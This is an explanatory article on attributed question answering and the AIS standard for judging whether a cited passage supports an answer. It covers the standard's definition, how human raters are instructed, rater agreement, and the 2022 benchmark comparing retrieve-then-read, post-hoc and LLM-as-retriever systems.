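# Attributed question answering as a way to evaluate retrieval-augmented systems

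## What attributed question answering is and what it replaced

Attributed question answering is a task in which a system must answer a question and point to a text that supports its answer. A person or another program then judges whether the text supports the answer, and the system's score is the share of its answers that pass. Researchers at Google proposed the task in 2022 to test language models that people use to look things up. Older tests, which compare an answer with an answer key, work badly on such models.

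### Retrieval-augmented systems

A language model can answer many factual questions using only its parameters, the numbers set during training. But it cannot show where an answer came from, its developers cannot easily update a single fact, and some of its answers are fluent but made up, an error known as "hallucination". A retrieval-augmented system partly addresses these problems by searching a body of text, called the corpus, and having a language model write an answer from the results.

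*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) combined a "Document Retriever", which picked out articles, with a "Document Reader", which found the answer inside them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave this design its current name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their reader writes its answer freely instead of copying a span of text.

Their corpus was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. In advance, one neural network turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A second network turns each question into a vector of the same length. The retriever multiplies the question's vector by each passage's vector number by number, adds up the products, and keeps the passages with the highest totals (five or ten during training). The reader joins the question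 to each retrieved passage and writes the answer a word at a time, giving more weight to the passages that the retriever scored higher. Replacing the corpus with a newer one updates the answers without retraining the model.

The answer need not come from the retrieved passages, though. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time. In another experiment, it wrote a clue about Ernest Hemingway. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the start of the title but had little effect on the rest, because the language model could finish the title unaided. Even when an answer is correct, someone therefore has to check whether the retrieved text supports it.

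### Scoring against an answer key

Standard question-answering benchmarks pair each question with one or more acceptable answers, called reference answers. A script compares the system's output with these references but does not check whether a source supports it. Under exact match, an answer counts only if it is identical to a reference after the script lower-cases both and removes punctuation and articles. If the question is who voices Marge in *The Simpsons* and the reference is "Julie Deborah Kavner", a system that answers "Julie Kavner" scores zero.

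A milder score gives partial credit for shared words, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of what a system returned that is right, and recall is the share of what it should have returned that it did. Both words of "Julie Kavner" occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2; the answer has two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.8. A system can easily raise one at the expense of the other. "Kavner" alone has perfect precision and a recall of one third, while a list of the whole cast would have perfect recall and very poor precision.

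An answer key works equally well for scoring a system that has no corpus. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) trained a language model to answer questions without consulting any outside source, and compared this to a closed-book exam. Testing a system that can search is then like giving an open-book exam. Researchers still use closed-book testing because it is convenient and takes few resources. For example, *NanoKnow* (2026) tests the same small models closed-book and then with a passage containing the answer, to measure how much the passage helps.

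The weak point is the answer key, which can be outdated or incomplete. Natural Questions includes the query "when was the last time clemson won the national championship", about an American university's football team, and the reference answer is 2016. Clemson won again in the 2018 season, so a system that reads an up-to-date corpus and answers "2018" scores zero, while one that repeats the old answer gets full marks. Even if the dataset's builders changed the key to "2018", "the 2018 season" would still fail, because the scoring script drops "the" but keeps "season". The deciding game took place in January 2019, so "2019" is also a fair answer if "when" is taken literally, and the key would need to include it too.

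Nobody can list every such variant in advance. "Jicheng" is a good answer to a question about Beijing's former name, but Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that it was missing from the answer key. Roberts and colleagues examined 150 answers that exact match had rejected. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, another twenty were to questions whose keys left out valid answers, and seventeen were to questions that nobody could answer without knowing which date or article they referred to. The problem is worse with newer models because they tend to reply in full sentences, which almost never match a two-word reference. One model in Kamalloo and colleagues' study scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% when people judged its answers.

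Many evaluators now use a language model instead of a script to compare answers with the reference. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes these graders, which decide whether an answer means the same as the reference, and argues that they introduce the grading model's bias. Even a perfect grader would only solve the problem of wording, since it should still reject "2018" when the reference is "2016".

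### An answer and a pointer

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, did away with the key. They assume a fixed corpus *C*, a set of units to which a system may attribute its answers; in their experiments these are the paragraphs of Wikipedia as it stood on 13 October 2021. A system *g* takes a question *x* and returns a pair:

*g*(*x*) = (*a*, *c*)

Here the answer *a* is a string of text, and the attribution *c* is the identifier of one unit in *C*. The judge looks at the question, the answer and the text that *c* identifies. The system may produce the pair in any way, such as searching before it writes or writing first and then looking for a supporting passage.

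Their opening example is the question "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" The system's answer is "Daredevil, Jessica Jones, Luke Cage, Iron Fist, The Defenders, The Punisher". Its pointer is to the Wikipedia paragraph on Marvel's Netflix series, which lists the six shows in that order, with the years each ran, and describes *The Defenders* as the culmination of the four before it. A judge can check the answer against that one paragraph in perhaps half a minute.

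The example paragraph gives only years, and both *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones* began in 2015, so only the order of the list shows which came first. (It was *Daredevil*, by seven months.) A strict judge might hesitate to accept that as support. The question also allows other answers, such as an order by season, and a different paragraph might support each of them. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that many questions have a large set of acceptable pairs of answer and passage, because several passages can support one answer and several answers can each have a supporting passage.

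"Attribution" has other meanings in research on language models. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for tracing a text to the model that generated it or to the training examples that shaped it. In attributed question answering, the source is always a passage outside the model, and the judge checks whether that passage supports the answer, not whether it caused the model to produce it.

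### Why score support

A practical argument for attributed question answering is that it makes answers easier to rate. Without a source or an answer key, a rater has to search the web for evidence, which is slow and for some questions doesn't work. When the system supplies a passage with its answer, the rater only has to read the passage and check whether it supports the answer. This is a narrower job than deciding whether the answer is true, so it is easier to write clear instructions for it, and raters should disagree less.

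Attributed question answering also removes the need for a complete list of right answers. In the Clemson case, the answer "2018" passes when paired with a paragraph recording the 2018 title, whatever the annotators wrote years earlier. Building a key of correct pairs instead is unlikely to work. Paid crowd workers looked for more supporting paragraphs for Natural Questions as part of KILT, a benchmark for knowledge-heavy tasks, but the average rose only from 1 to 1.57 per question and answer. Bohnet and colleagues therefore used human ratings of each new output as their gold standard. This means every new answer needs a new judgement, whereas an answer key can be reused.

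Attribution also lets the user open the source and see how trustworthy it is and what qualifications it contains. Bohnet and colleagues consider it extremely hard to judge whether any but the simplest claims are factual, and they deliberately designed their method not to require it. Raters instead apply a standard called AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources), under which a statement passes if one can truthfully put "according to this source" in front of it. This is a real limitation, because an answer faithful to a mistaken source passes and a true answer with an irrelevant citation fails.

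Others had reached similar ideas shortly before. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and collect references, mainly so that raters could check its answers without doing their own research. They warned that this rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (March 2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues had DeepMind's GopherCite back each answer with a verbatim quotation. They asked raters whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and cautioned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Both projects used live web search. Bohnet and colleagues also objected that GopherCite's evaluation covered a single system and kept only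 115 of 307 questions, because raters had skipped the rest. They contributed a fixed corpus and a single definition of success, so that very different systems could be compared on the same questions.

They chose short answers because these are the simplest case, and they expected the method to carry over to longer text. The question "when did the first dinosaurs live" with the answer "230 million years ago" amounts to the statement "the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago", and a long answer is largely a series of such statements. Its citations can then be scored for recall and precision. Suppose an answer makes four statements and has six citations. If the cited passages support three of the statements, citation recall is 3/4. If four of the citations help to support the statements they are attached to, citation precision is 4/6. *InsightRAG* (2026) reports both measures for machine-written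 literature surveys, and *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces them back through Bohnet and colleagues to AIS.

### Entailment and correlation

Because human judgements are expensive, researchers look for programs that can stand in for them. One such program is an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether one text entails another. A text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that Lewis and colleagues used, has three labels for claims: supported, refuted, and not enough information. Given the Marvel paragraph, "*Jessica Jones* ran for longer than *Luke Cage*" is supported, since the years are 2015–2019 and 2016–2018. "*Luke Cage* ran until 2020" is refuted. For "*Jessica Jones* had more viewers than *Luke Cage*" there is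 not enough information, though the claim may be true. In attributed question answering, only the supported claim passes.

To find out whether a program can replace human judges, researchers score the same systems with both and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. The Pearson coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. If people give three systems 40, 50 and 60, and a program gives them 45, 55 and 65, the coefficient is 1, although each of the program's scores is five points too high. Kendall's tau uses only rankings. It is the share of system pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently, so it is 1/3 when a program swaps one pair out of three.

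A program's scores can also correlate highly with people's scores across systems even when it judges individual answers poorly. If people accept 50 of a system's 100 answers and the program accepts only the other 50, both give the system the same score.

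## What counts as support, and how people judge it

Bohnet and colleagues took the AIS standard from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which defined it for any program that writes statements about the world, including chatbots and programs that summarise news articles. Researchers had long asked people to check such text against its source, but the criteria varied from paper to paper, and few papers published instructions that others could reuse.

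### The "according to" test

The definition starts with the *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time *t* at which someone utters it. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is one. "He was 25 years old" isn't, because nothing identifies "he". "George Harrison was 25 years old" isn't either, because a reader can't tell which moment in his life it describes. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, but whether it is true depends on *t*. Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

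A system that produces a standalone proposition *s* must also supply *P*, a set of one or more parts of a corpus *K* (which Bohnet and colleagues call *C*). The parts can be paragraphs, sentences or pieces of a database of facts. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to *P*, *s*", taking *s* as uttered at time *t*.

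For the sentence about Harrison's age, suppose *P* is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but he turned 25 in February 1968, so it is reasonable to say that according to the paragraph he was 25 when the album came out. The test therefore allows inference, and the evaluator decides how much by setting the "chosen level of confidence".

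### Meaning in context

Most sentences in a conversation cannot be fully understood on their own. For example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it was released, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues test the full meaning of this reply in context, which they call its *explicature*, a term from linguistics. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released".

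More exactly, the context *c* of a sentence is everything said before it plus the time *t*. (In attributed question answering *c* stands for the citation, which is a different thing.) An explicature *E*(*c*, *s*) is a paraphrase of *s* that a reader can interpret with the earlier text deleted and only the time kept, and that is true under the same conditions as *s* was in its context. If the meaning of *s* is unclear even in context, it has no explicature and counts as uninterpretable. A sentence then meets the AIS standard if four conditions hold:

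1. The system supplies parts *P* of a corpus *K* along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition.
4. The explicature, read at time *t*, passes the "according to" test against *P*.

Explicatures let the definition cover short answers. If a user asks which network *Days of Our Lives* is on, "NBC" is only a name, but its explicature is "*Days of Our Lives* is on NBC", which a passage can support. Answering the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles" would fail the second condition, because nobody has mentioned a band.

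Questions fail the third condition. If the system adds "Have you heard that album?", the explicature is clear, but no source can support a question. Rashkin and colleagues leave such cases to future work, and suggest that evaluators might score only declarative sentences or check what the question presupposes.

It is harder to say how much context an explicature must include. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which a host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. A fact-checker given only the extract "John Smith supports government regulations" could find Smith opposing regulation of health care or AI and call the extract false, although this evidence does not contradict the original sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024)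 describes a similar problem with very short cited statements, including one where it is unclear what is being called "novel".

### Arithmetic, background knowledge and pronouns

Rashkin and colleagues list some invented cases that they expect to divide raters. In one, the source gives the running time of the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring* as 178 minutes, *The Two Towers* as 179 and *The Return of the King* as 201. The system states that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, and adding three numbers is no bigger a step than working out Harrison's age. But the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which the source does not mention, and assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, which the source specifies only for the first. I expect most people would accept the answer anyway, but a strict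 rater could reasonably reject it.

Even the Harrison example relies on background knowledge. The paragraph refers to "his debut solo album", and a reader takes "his" to mean Harrison's because George is usually a man's name and musicians release albums. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text, but nobody can do that completely.

People disagreed about whether a document that gives only part of a person's name can support a claim about that person. One system reported that Ann Veneman had received an award in 2009, citing a document that calls her only "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters decided that this was not support, since the document might be about another Veneman. In another case, the answer was about a charity fund created by John Mayer, and the document mostly calls him "mayer". The raters accepted the answer,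 but two of the paper's co-authors, acting as experts, rejected it. The experts seem too strict to me, because the same document also mentions "exclusive john mayer items". Rashkin and colleagues eventually had to set conventions, such as when a source must give both first and last name.

### Two questions for each rater

Raters answer two yes/no questions about each output, so they don't need to learn the formal definition. The first is whether all of the information in the output is interpretable to them. At this point they see any preceding conversation but not the source. Only raters who answer yes then see the source and answer the second question, whether it fully supports all of the information in the output.

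Hiding the source from raters matters because people are used to cooperating in conversation and will work out what an unclear sentence means if they can. When asked who sings in the film *Walk Hard: The Dewey Cox Story*, one system replied that "he and john c. Reilly" sang all the songs. A rater who could see the source might well work out who "he" is and not notice that the answer is unclear. Rashkin and colleagues found that raters were strict about clarity only when they could not see the source.

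To judge support, raters are instructed to put "according to the document" in front of the response and ask whether the result is accurate. They also ask whether the source's author would agree with the response's interpretation, a test taken from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network. An answer fails if it is misleadingly worded, omits important context, or changes even a slight detail.

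Five people judged each item, and the majority decided. They came from a team of nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the annotators explained every rating in writing, and the researchers used the explanations to find common errors and revise the instructions.

Raters could also flag an item, which removed it from the scores. Reasons for flagging include missing or garbled text, a source that only an expert could follow, such as a table of the reactions in the Krebs cycle, and a source too vague to judge. One vague passage says that "the event" will take place in the Bahamas without naming the event. This is very close to the Veneman case, but the Veneman answer counts as a failure instead of being removed.

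### What the human study found

Rashkin and colleagues tried the procedure on four datasets, with 200 outputs from each system. QReCC contains conversations in which a user asks a series of questions, and Wizard of Wikipedia has chattier conversations based on Wikipedia. CNN/DM pairs news articles with summaries, and ToTTo asks for a sentence describing part of a table. The evaluators fixed each source in advance, so the study measured how well systems stick to a given text, not whether they can find one. "Reference" in the table means the dataset's human-written text. The last column is the product of the other two.

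| Dataset and system | Interpretable (%) | Supported, of those (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC: T5 small, pretrained only | 43.0 | 82.6 | 35.5 |
| QReCC: T5 base, pretrained only | 47.0 | 69.1 | 32.5 |
| QReCC: T5 small, fine-tuned, no document | 57.8 | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| QReCC: T5 small, fine-tuned, with document | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| QReCC: reference | 99.0 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia: T5 | 98.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
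| Wizard of Wikipedia: T5 with controls | 99.5 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia: reference | 100.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| CNN/DM: MatchSum | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89.5 |
| CNN/DM: BigBird | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| CNN/DM: reference | 86.0 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
| ToTTo: ByT5 base | 78.9 | 88.5 | 69.8 |
| ToTTo: T5 base | 91.1 | 86.6 | 78.9 |
| ToTTo: reference | 83.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |

The results were mostly what one would expect if the ratings measure support. Among the versions of T5, a language model from Google, the one that never saw the document scored very badly. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a T5 version trained with extra controls to stay close to its source scored far better than the ordinary one. MatchSum, which builds summaries by copying sentences from the article, scored above BigBird, which writes its own.

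The human-written references did surprisingly poorly. The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were supposed to be engaging, and they added remarks such as "my parents are from kentucky!" The CNN/DM references come from the highlights that journalists attached to their articles. One says that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article never mentions, perhaps because sports readers already knew. A QReCC reference dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the passage gives no year. A model trained to imitate texts like these will learn to add information that isn't in its source.

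### The denominator

Without fine-tuning, the smallest T5 model in the QReCC study produced an interpretable answer 43.0% of the time. Raters found 82.6% of those answers supported, close to the fine-tuned model's 87.9%, and Rashkin and colleagues do not mark the smaller model's score as significantly below the best in its column. But as a share of all questions, only about 36% got an interpretable and supported answer from the small model, against 87% from the fine-tuned one.

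A score computed only on interpretable answers can also reverse a ranking. On ToTTo, ByT5 base has a slightly higher support score than T5 base (88.5% against 86.6%), but T5 base leads by nine points on all outputs. Some of that lead arises because raters flagged 5% of T5 base's outputs and none of ByT5's, mostly for garbled characters, which are errors by the system. If those outputs counted as failures, T5 base would drop to about 75%.

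The split into two scores is useful to a developer, who can see whether a system writes badly or misuses its source. The danger is in quoting the support score alone, since a system then gains by being incomprehensible whenever it would have been wrong. Bohnet and colleagues kept the two questions and the five raters but reported a single number. For *n* test questions,

score = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*ᵢ

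where *h*ᵢ is 1 if most of the raters answered yes to both questions about answer *i*, and 0 otherwise. An unclear answer therefore counts as a failure. The vote is also stricter. Under the staged procedure, an answer that three of five raters find clear goes forward, and only those three judge its support. Under Bohnet and colleagues' rule, at least three of the five must find it both clear and supported.

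### All or nothing

The support question covers *all* of the information in an answer, so a single unsupported detail makes the whole answer fail. In one example from the raters' instructions, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened. "The subway was first opened in 1904" passes, but "late 1904" fails. In another example, the answer names six basketball players as four-time winners of an award, but the source credits only two of them with four wins and the others with three. Both failing answers score zero, the same as a completely invented answer.

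Some later evaluators record partial support as well. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,742 pairs of sentence and cited passage from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation for which the US standards institute NIST provides judges. People found full support in 2,752 pairs, partial support in 1,652 and none in 2,338. A strict yes/no rule would fail the last two groups, and about 41% of those failures would be sentences that the passage partly supported. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) keeps the three grades.

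The rule also makes long answers more likely to fail. If each of ten statements independently has a 95% chance of being fully supported, the whole answer passes about 60% of the time. Rashkin and colleagues still had raters judge whole summaries, because individually accurate sentences can mislead together, for example when a summary puts events in the wrong order.

Yes/no ratings do have an advantage, though, because people seem to have quite different ideas of what partial support is. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two independent annotators labelled the same 100 claims, and one used the label "partial" ten times while the other used it three times. *ragR* (2026), which presents evaluation software for the programming language R, describes a compromise in which annotators gave zero to a compound statement if an important part of it lacked support. Raters can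 then overlook trivial unsupported details, but they have to agree on what is important.

### How far raters agree

Raw agreement can flatter raters. Two people who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of annotators. When the two annotators of the 100 claims chose between supported and not supported, they agreed on 94. Kappa was 0.81, which implies that they would have agreed on about 68 by chance. With four possible verdicts, they agreed on 91 and kappa fell to 0.74.

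In Rashkin and colleagues' study, pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 92% of support judgements, and alpha ranged from 0.69 on summaries to 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia. This is good agreement given how many cases are borderline. Agreement on whether an output was interpretable varied more, from 0.91 on QReCC to 0.46 on summaries.

The two co-authors who acted as experts also rated 50 examples each from QReCC and CNN/DM. On support, the raters' alpha with the experts was 0.54 and 0.61, respectively. On whether summaries were interpretable, it was −0.04, meaning no agreement beyond chance. Raters accepted vague summaries that the experts rejected, such as one in which a university lecturer says that anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours, without saying what they would taste. Rashkin and colleagues tolerate this because the interpretability question serves only as a filter. But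 the support score is calculated only over the examples that pass the filter, so lenient raters change that score too.

Longer and more varied material seems to lower agreement. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for long answers to questions about images, reports a kappa of only 0.588 for whether the sources support an answer, although its graduate-student raters had to pass a qualification task. Thakur and colleagues had an independent person re-judge 537 sentence-passage pairs to study disagreements between the human judges and an automatic one. The kappa between this person and the original human judges was 0.07, which probably understates how well people agree on ordinary judgements, because the study was about disputed ones. Still, human judges do miss things. One sentence in the TREC data attributes Taylor Swift's breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal to an age gap and adds that her relationship with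 Joe Jonas was less fraught. The human judge marked it as fully supported, though the passage, as Thakur and colleagues print it, never mentions Jonas.

Human rating is also slow. Rashkin and colleagues' raters needed 73 seconds per conversational item once they had practice, and more than four minutes per summary. At 73 seconds per rating, having five raters judge each of 1,000 short answers from one system would take about 100 hours in total. This explains the interest in AutoAIS, an automatic estimate of the same judgement.

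### What AIS leaves out

Rashkin and colleagues wanted to measure support alone, so they instruct raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and leave that to a separate task. A trained rater can decide whether a document supports a sentence by reading the two texts, but judging the document's reliability also depends on its author, its date and what other sources say. A score that mixed the two judgments would be hard to interpret. Rashkin and colleagues regard checking against a known source as necessary but not sufficient for fact-checking, since a false answer can pass if its source supports it. Later evaluators have often kept the rule. Annotators for *ragR*, for example, judged support by the supplied text and not by general truth.

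People judging support also don't consider whether the answer is relevant to the question. When asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, one system listed the bands at its forefront. The answer passed because the document supported the list, even though the answer contained no date.

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that AIS is too narrow a standard for citations. In its example, a system cites the script of a science-fiction film to support a statement about inertia. The citation gets full marks under AIS, even if the system also retrieved a physics book and should have cited that instead. The paper also points out that some statements need no citation, such as an opening line that repeats the question or a conclusion that follows from earlier sentences in the answer. Its annotators put 13% of the statements in machine-written answers into this group. AIS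 has no category for them, so a long answer can lose marks for sentences that need no citation.

Xu and colleagues showed annotators all the retrieved passages and had them mark which citations they would add or delete, then rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5. Annotators added a more credible source in 6.7% of their decisions about citations and deleted a misleading one in 6.9%. Agreement on the ratings (alpha = 0.774) was about as high as on the yes/no support judgements in Rashkin and colleagues' study. So raters seem able to take source quality into account without agreeing less, at least after three rounds of pilot annotation. However, they only had to compare each source with the other retrieved passages, which is easier than judging whether a source is trustworthy in general.

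## How the first benchmark compared systems

Rashkin and colleagues gave every system its source in advance. Bohnet and colleagues applied the same two rating questions to systems that had to find a source themselves, and compared three designs on one set of questions. They also scored the answers by exact match, and the system with the best ratings did not have the best exact-match score.

### The test

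The benchmark used the short-answer questions from the validation set of Natural Questions. Systems could cite any paragraph of Wikipedia as it stood in October 2021. Because human rating is expensive, the researchers drew 1,000 questions at random. Five people judged each answer, after practising on repeated examples with feedback until they performed well.

The score, written *E*[*g*] for a system *g*, is the share of the 1,000 answers that passed the majority vote. *E* stands for expected value, because the score uses a sample of questions and raters to estimate how the system would do on all such questions with all such raters. For a system that scores 65.5%, the standard error is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 1000), or about 1.5 points. Bohnet and colleagues got the same figure by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the results and measuring how much the score varies. A two-point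 gap between systems could therefore easily be due to chance, but a ten-point gap almost certainly reflects a real difference.

### Three designs

A *retrieve-then-read* system searches before it writes an answer. The best version uses GTR, a neural retriever that compares vectors much as Lewis and colleagues' system did, to fetch 50 paragraphs based on the question alone. A second model, the reranker, rescores the paragraphs and ranks the most promising one first. The reader, a model with 3 billion parameters, receives only that paragraph. For the question "who does marge's voice on the simpsons", it writes "Julie Kavner" and returns the paragraph as its pointer.

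*Post-hoc retrieval* answers the question before looking for a source. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, answers from memory after a prompt with 64 sample questions and answers. The system then joins the question and the answer into one query, which GTR uses to fetch 50 paragraphs. It returns the highest-scoring paragraph that contains the answer string. That paragraph may not support the answer, since Kavner's name also occurs in paragraphs about her other roles.

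The best post-hoc system picks the 64 examples most similar to the question from the full Natural Questions training set. The low-resource version uses 64 random examples and searches with BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and needs no training. It therefore needs only 64 labelled examples in total, while the best retrieve-then-read system used the whole training set for both its retriever and its reader.

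In the *LLM-as-retriever* design, the language model itself identifies the source. Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on Natural Questions and on questions another model had generated from Wikipedia sentences, so that it would write an answer and the URL of a Wikipedia page. BM25 then picks a paragraph from that page. For the question about Marge, the model has to produce both Kavner's name and the URL of a page that mentions the role without searching for either.

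### Two rankings

These are the results for the best system of each design, plus the low-resource one. "Best" means the highest human score.

| System | Exact match (%) | Human AIS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 65.5 ± 1.5 |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5 | 55.6 ± 1.5 |
| Low-resource post-hoc | 39.5 | 48.6 ± 1.6 |
| LLM-as-retriever | 50.1 | 46.0 ± 1.6 |

The model that names URLs ranks first by exact match and last by AIS, while retrieve-then-read ranks third by exact match and first by AIS. The two measures rank only two of the six pairs of systems in the same order, so Kendall's tau is −1/3. On AIS, the ten-point lead of retrieve-then-read is far outside the margin of error, but the order of the bottom two systems could be chance. Retrieve-then-read still failed on about a third of the questions, though its score rose to 71.4% when an entailment model chose among the 50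 paragraphs.

Exact match scores only the answer, so a model can do well by knowing a lot. PaLM's exact match on Natural Questions rises from 14.6% with 8 billion parameters to 27.6% with 62 billion and 39.6% with 540 billion. AIS also requires the cited paragraph to support the answer. The model that names URLs matched the answer key on 50.1% of questions, but raters judged its answers supported on only 46.0%, so at least some of its correct answers came with a paragraph that didn't support them.

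Retrieve-then-read shows the opposite gap, since at least about a quarter of its answers satisfied the raters but did not match the answer key. The reader takes its answer from the paragraph it cites, so the paragraph probably supports the answer if it is about the question. But the answer then follows the paragraph's wording and date, which may differ from those of the key. In the version where the reader saw all 50 paragraphs, exact match rose to 53.3%, higher than for any other design, and AIS was 63.3%.

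The choice of samples in PaLM's prompt had a similarly uneven effect. Using samples that resemble the question instead of random ones raised exact match from 39.5% to 49.5%, but raised AIS by less than four points with GTR as the retriever and by half a point with BM25. This is probably because the model can pick up the answer key's usual phrasing from similar questions, which improves exact match but doesn't affect whether a rater finds that a paragraph supports the answer.

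Bohnet and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.45 between exact match and AIS across all the versions they tested, compared with 0.96 between AutoAIS and AIS. I wouldn't put much weight on the 0.45. The correlation is about 0.68 for the 16 versions with human ratings in the paper's ablation tables, which list variants of the retrieve-then-read and post-hoc systems. It drops to about 0.25 without the weakest version, which scored 20.2% on exact match and 26.0% on AIS. Exact match can therefore identify a very bad system, but it is a poor guide to which of several decent systems best supports its answers.

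### Why the measures disagree

The researchers read the disagreements and found three main causes. Two are the familiar problems with answer keys, as in the Kavner and Clemson cases. The third is that a question can have several valid answers. For "where did the tea come from in the boston tea party", the key lists England and the East India Company. One system answered "China" and cited a paragraph saying that the Tea Act allowed the company "to sell tea from China in American colonies". The ships came from England and the tea was grown in China, so both answers are reasonable.

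The paper doesn't report how common each cause was. All three explain only cases where the raters accept an answer that the key rejects. They can't explain why the model that names URLs scored lower on AIS than on exact match. That requires answers that match the key but have a bad pointer, and the paper gives no examples of these.

### What the released ratings made possible

Bohnet and colleagues published all the system outputs with the human and automatic ratings. The paper reports human scores for 19 system versions, which at 1,000 questions and five raters comes to about 95,000 individual judgements. They suggested that evaluators could reuse an old verdict when a new system produced the same pair of answer and passage. This only helps when pairs recur, which is unlikely for questions with many acceptable pairs. They also suggested that researchers could use the ratings to train better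 automatic judges.

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) followed the second suggestion. They combined 2,304 of the rated items with items from six other datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. They used 2,000 of the 2,304 for training, 74 for development and 230 for testing.

The ratings also let statisticians test ways of getting more out of a few human judgements. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from this estimate of a system's true score:

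estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *f* is the automatic judge's verdict and *y* the human one. The first sum runs over a large set of *N* unrated answers, and the second over a small set of *n* answers that people have rated. Suppose the automatic judge accepts 52% of the unrated answers. On the rated ones it accepts 54% and people accept 56%. The judge is two points too strict, so we add two points to 52% and estimate 54%. The correction removes the judge's bias. If the judge usually agrees with people, the correction also varies little, and the estimate is more precise than one from the human ratings alone. The researchers tried methods of this kind on the best retrieve-then-read and post-hoc systems, with 1,000 human and 3,000 automatic labels.

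### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

The 2022 comparison changed two things at once. In post-hoc retrieval, PaLM answered without reading any passages, and the system chose the passage afterward. Most later studies separate these two factors by letting the model read passages first and comparing a model that inserts citations as it writes with one whose citations are added later.

Searching before writing has become the usual approach. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, 58% of the methods that rely on outside evidence retrieve it first, and 18% look for it afterward. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that commercial systems mostly cite as they write or select passages beforehand. Even with a search tool, models sometimes invent URLs. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations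 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts a URL as invented if it doesn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy. By this test, 3.0% of the URLs from a search version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.8% of those from a search version of GPT-4o were invented. Naming URLs from memory is presumably less reliable, which fits with LLM-as-retriever finishing last in 2022.

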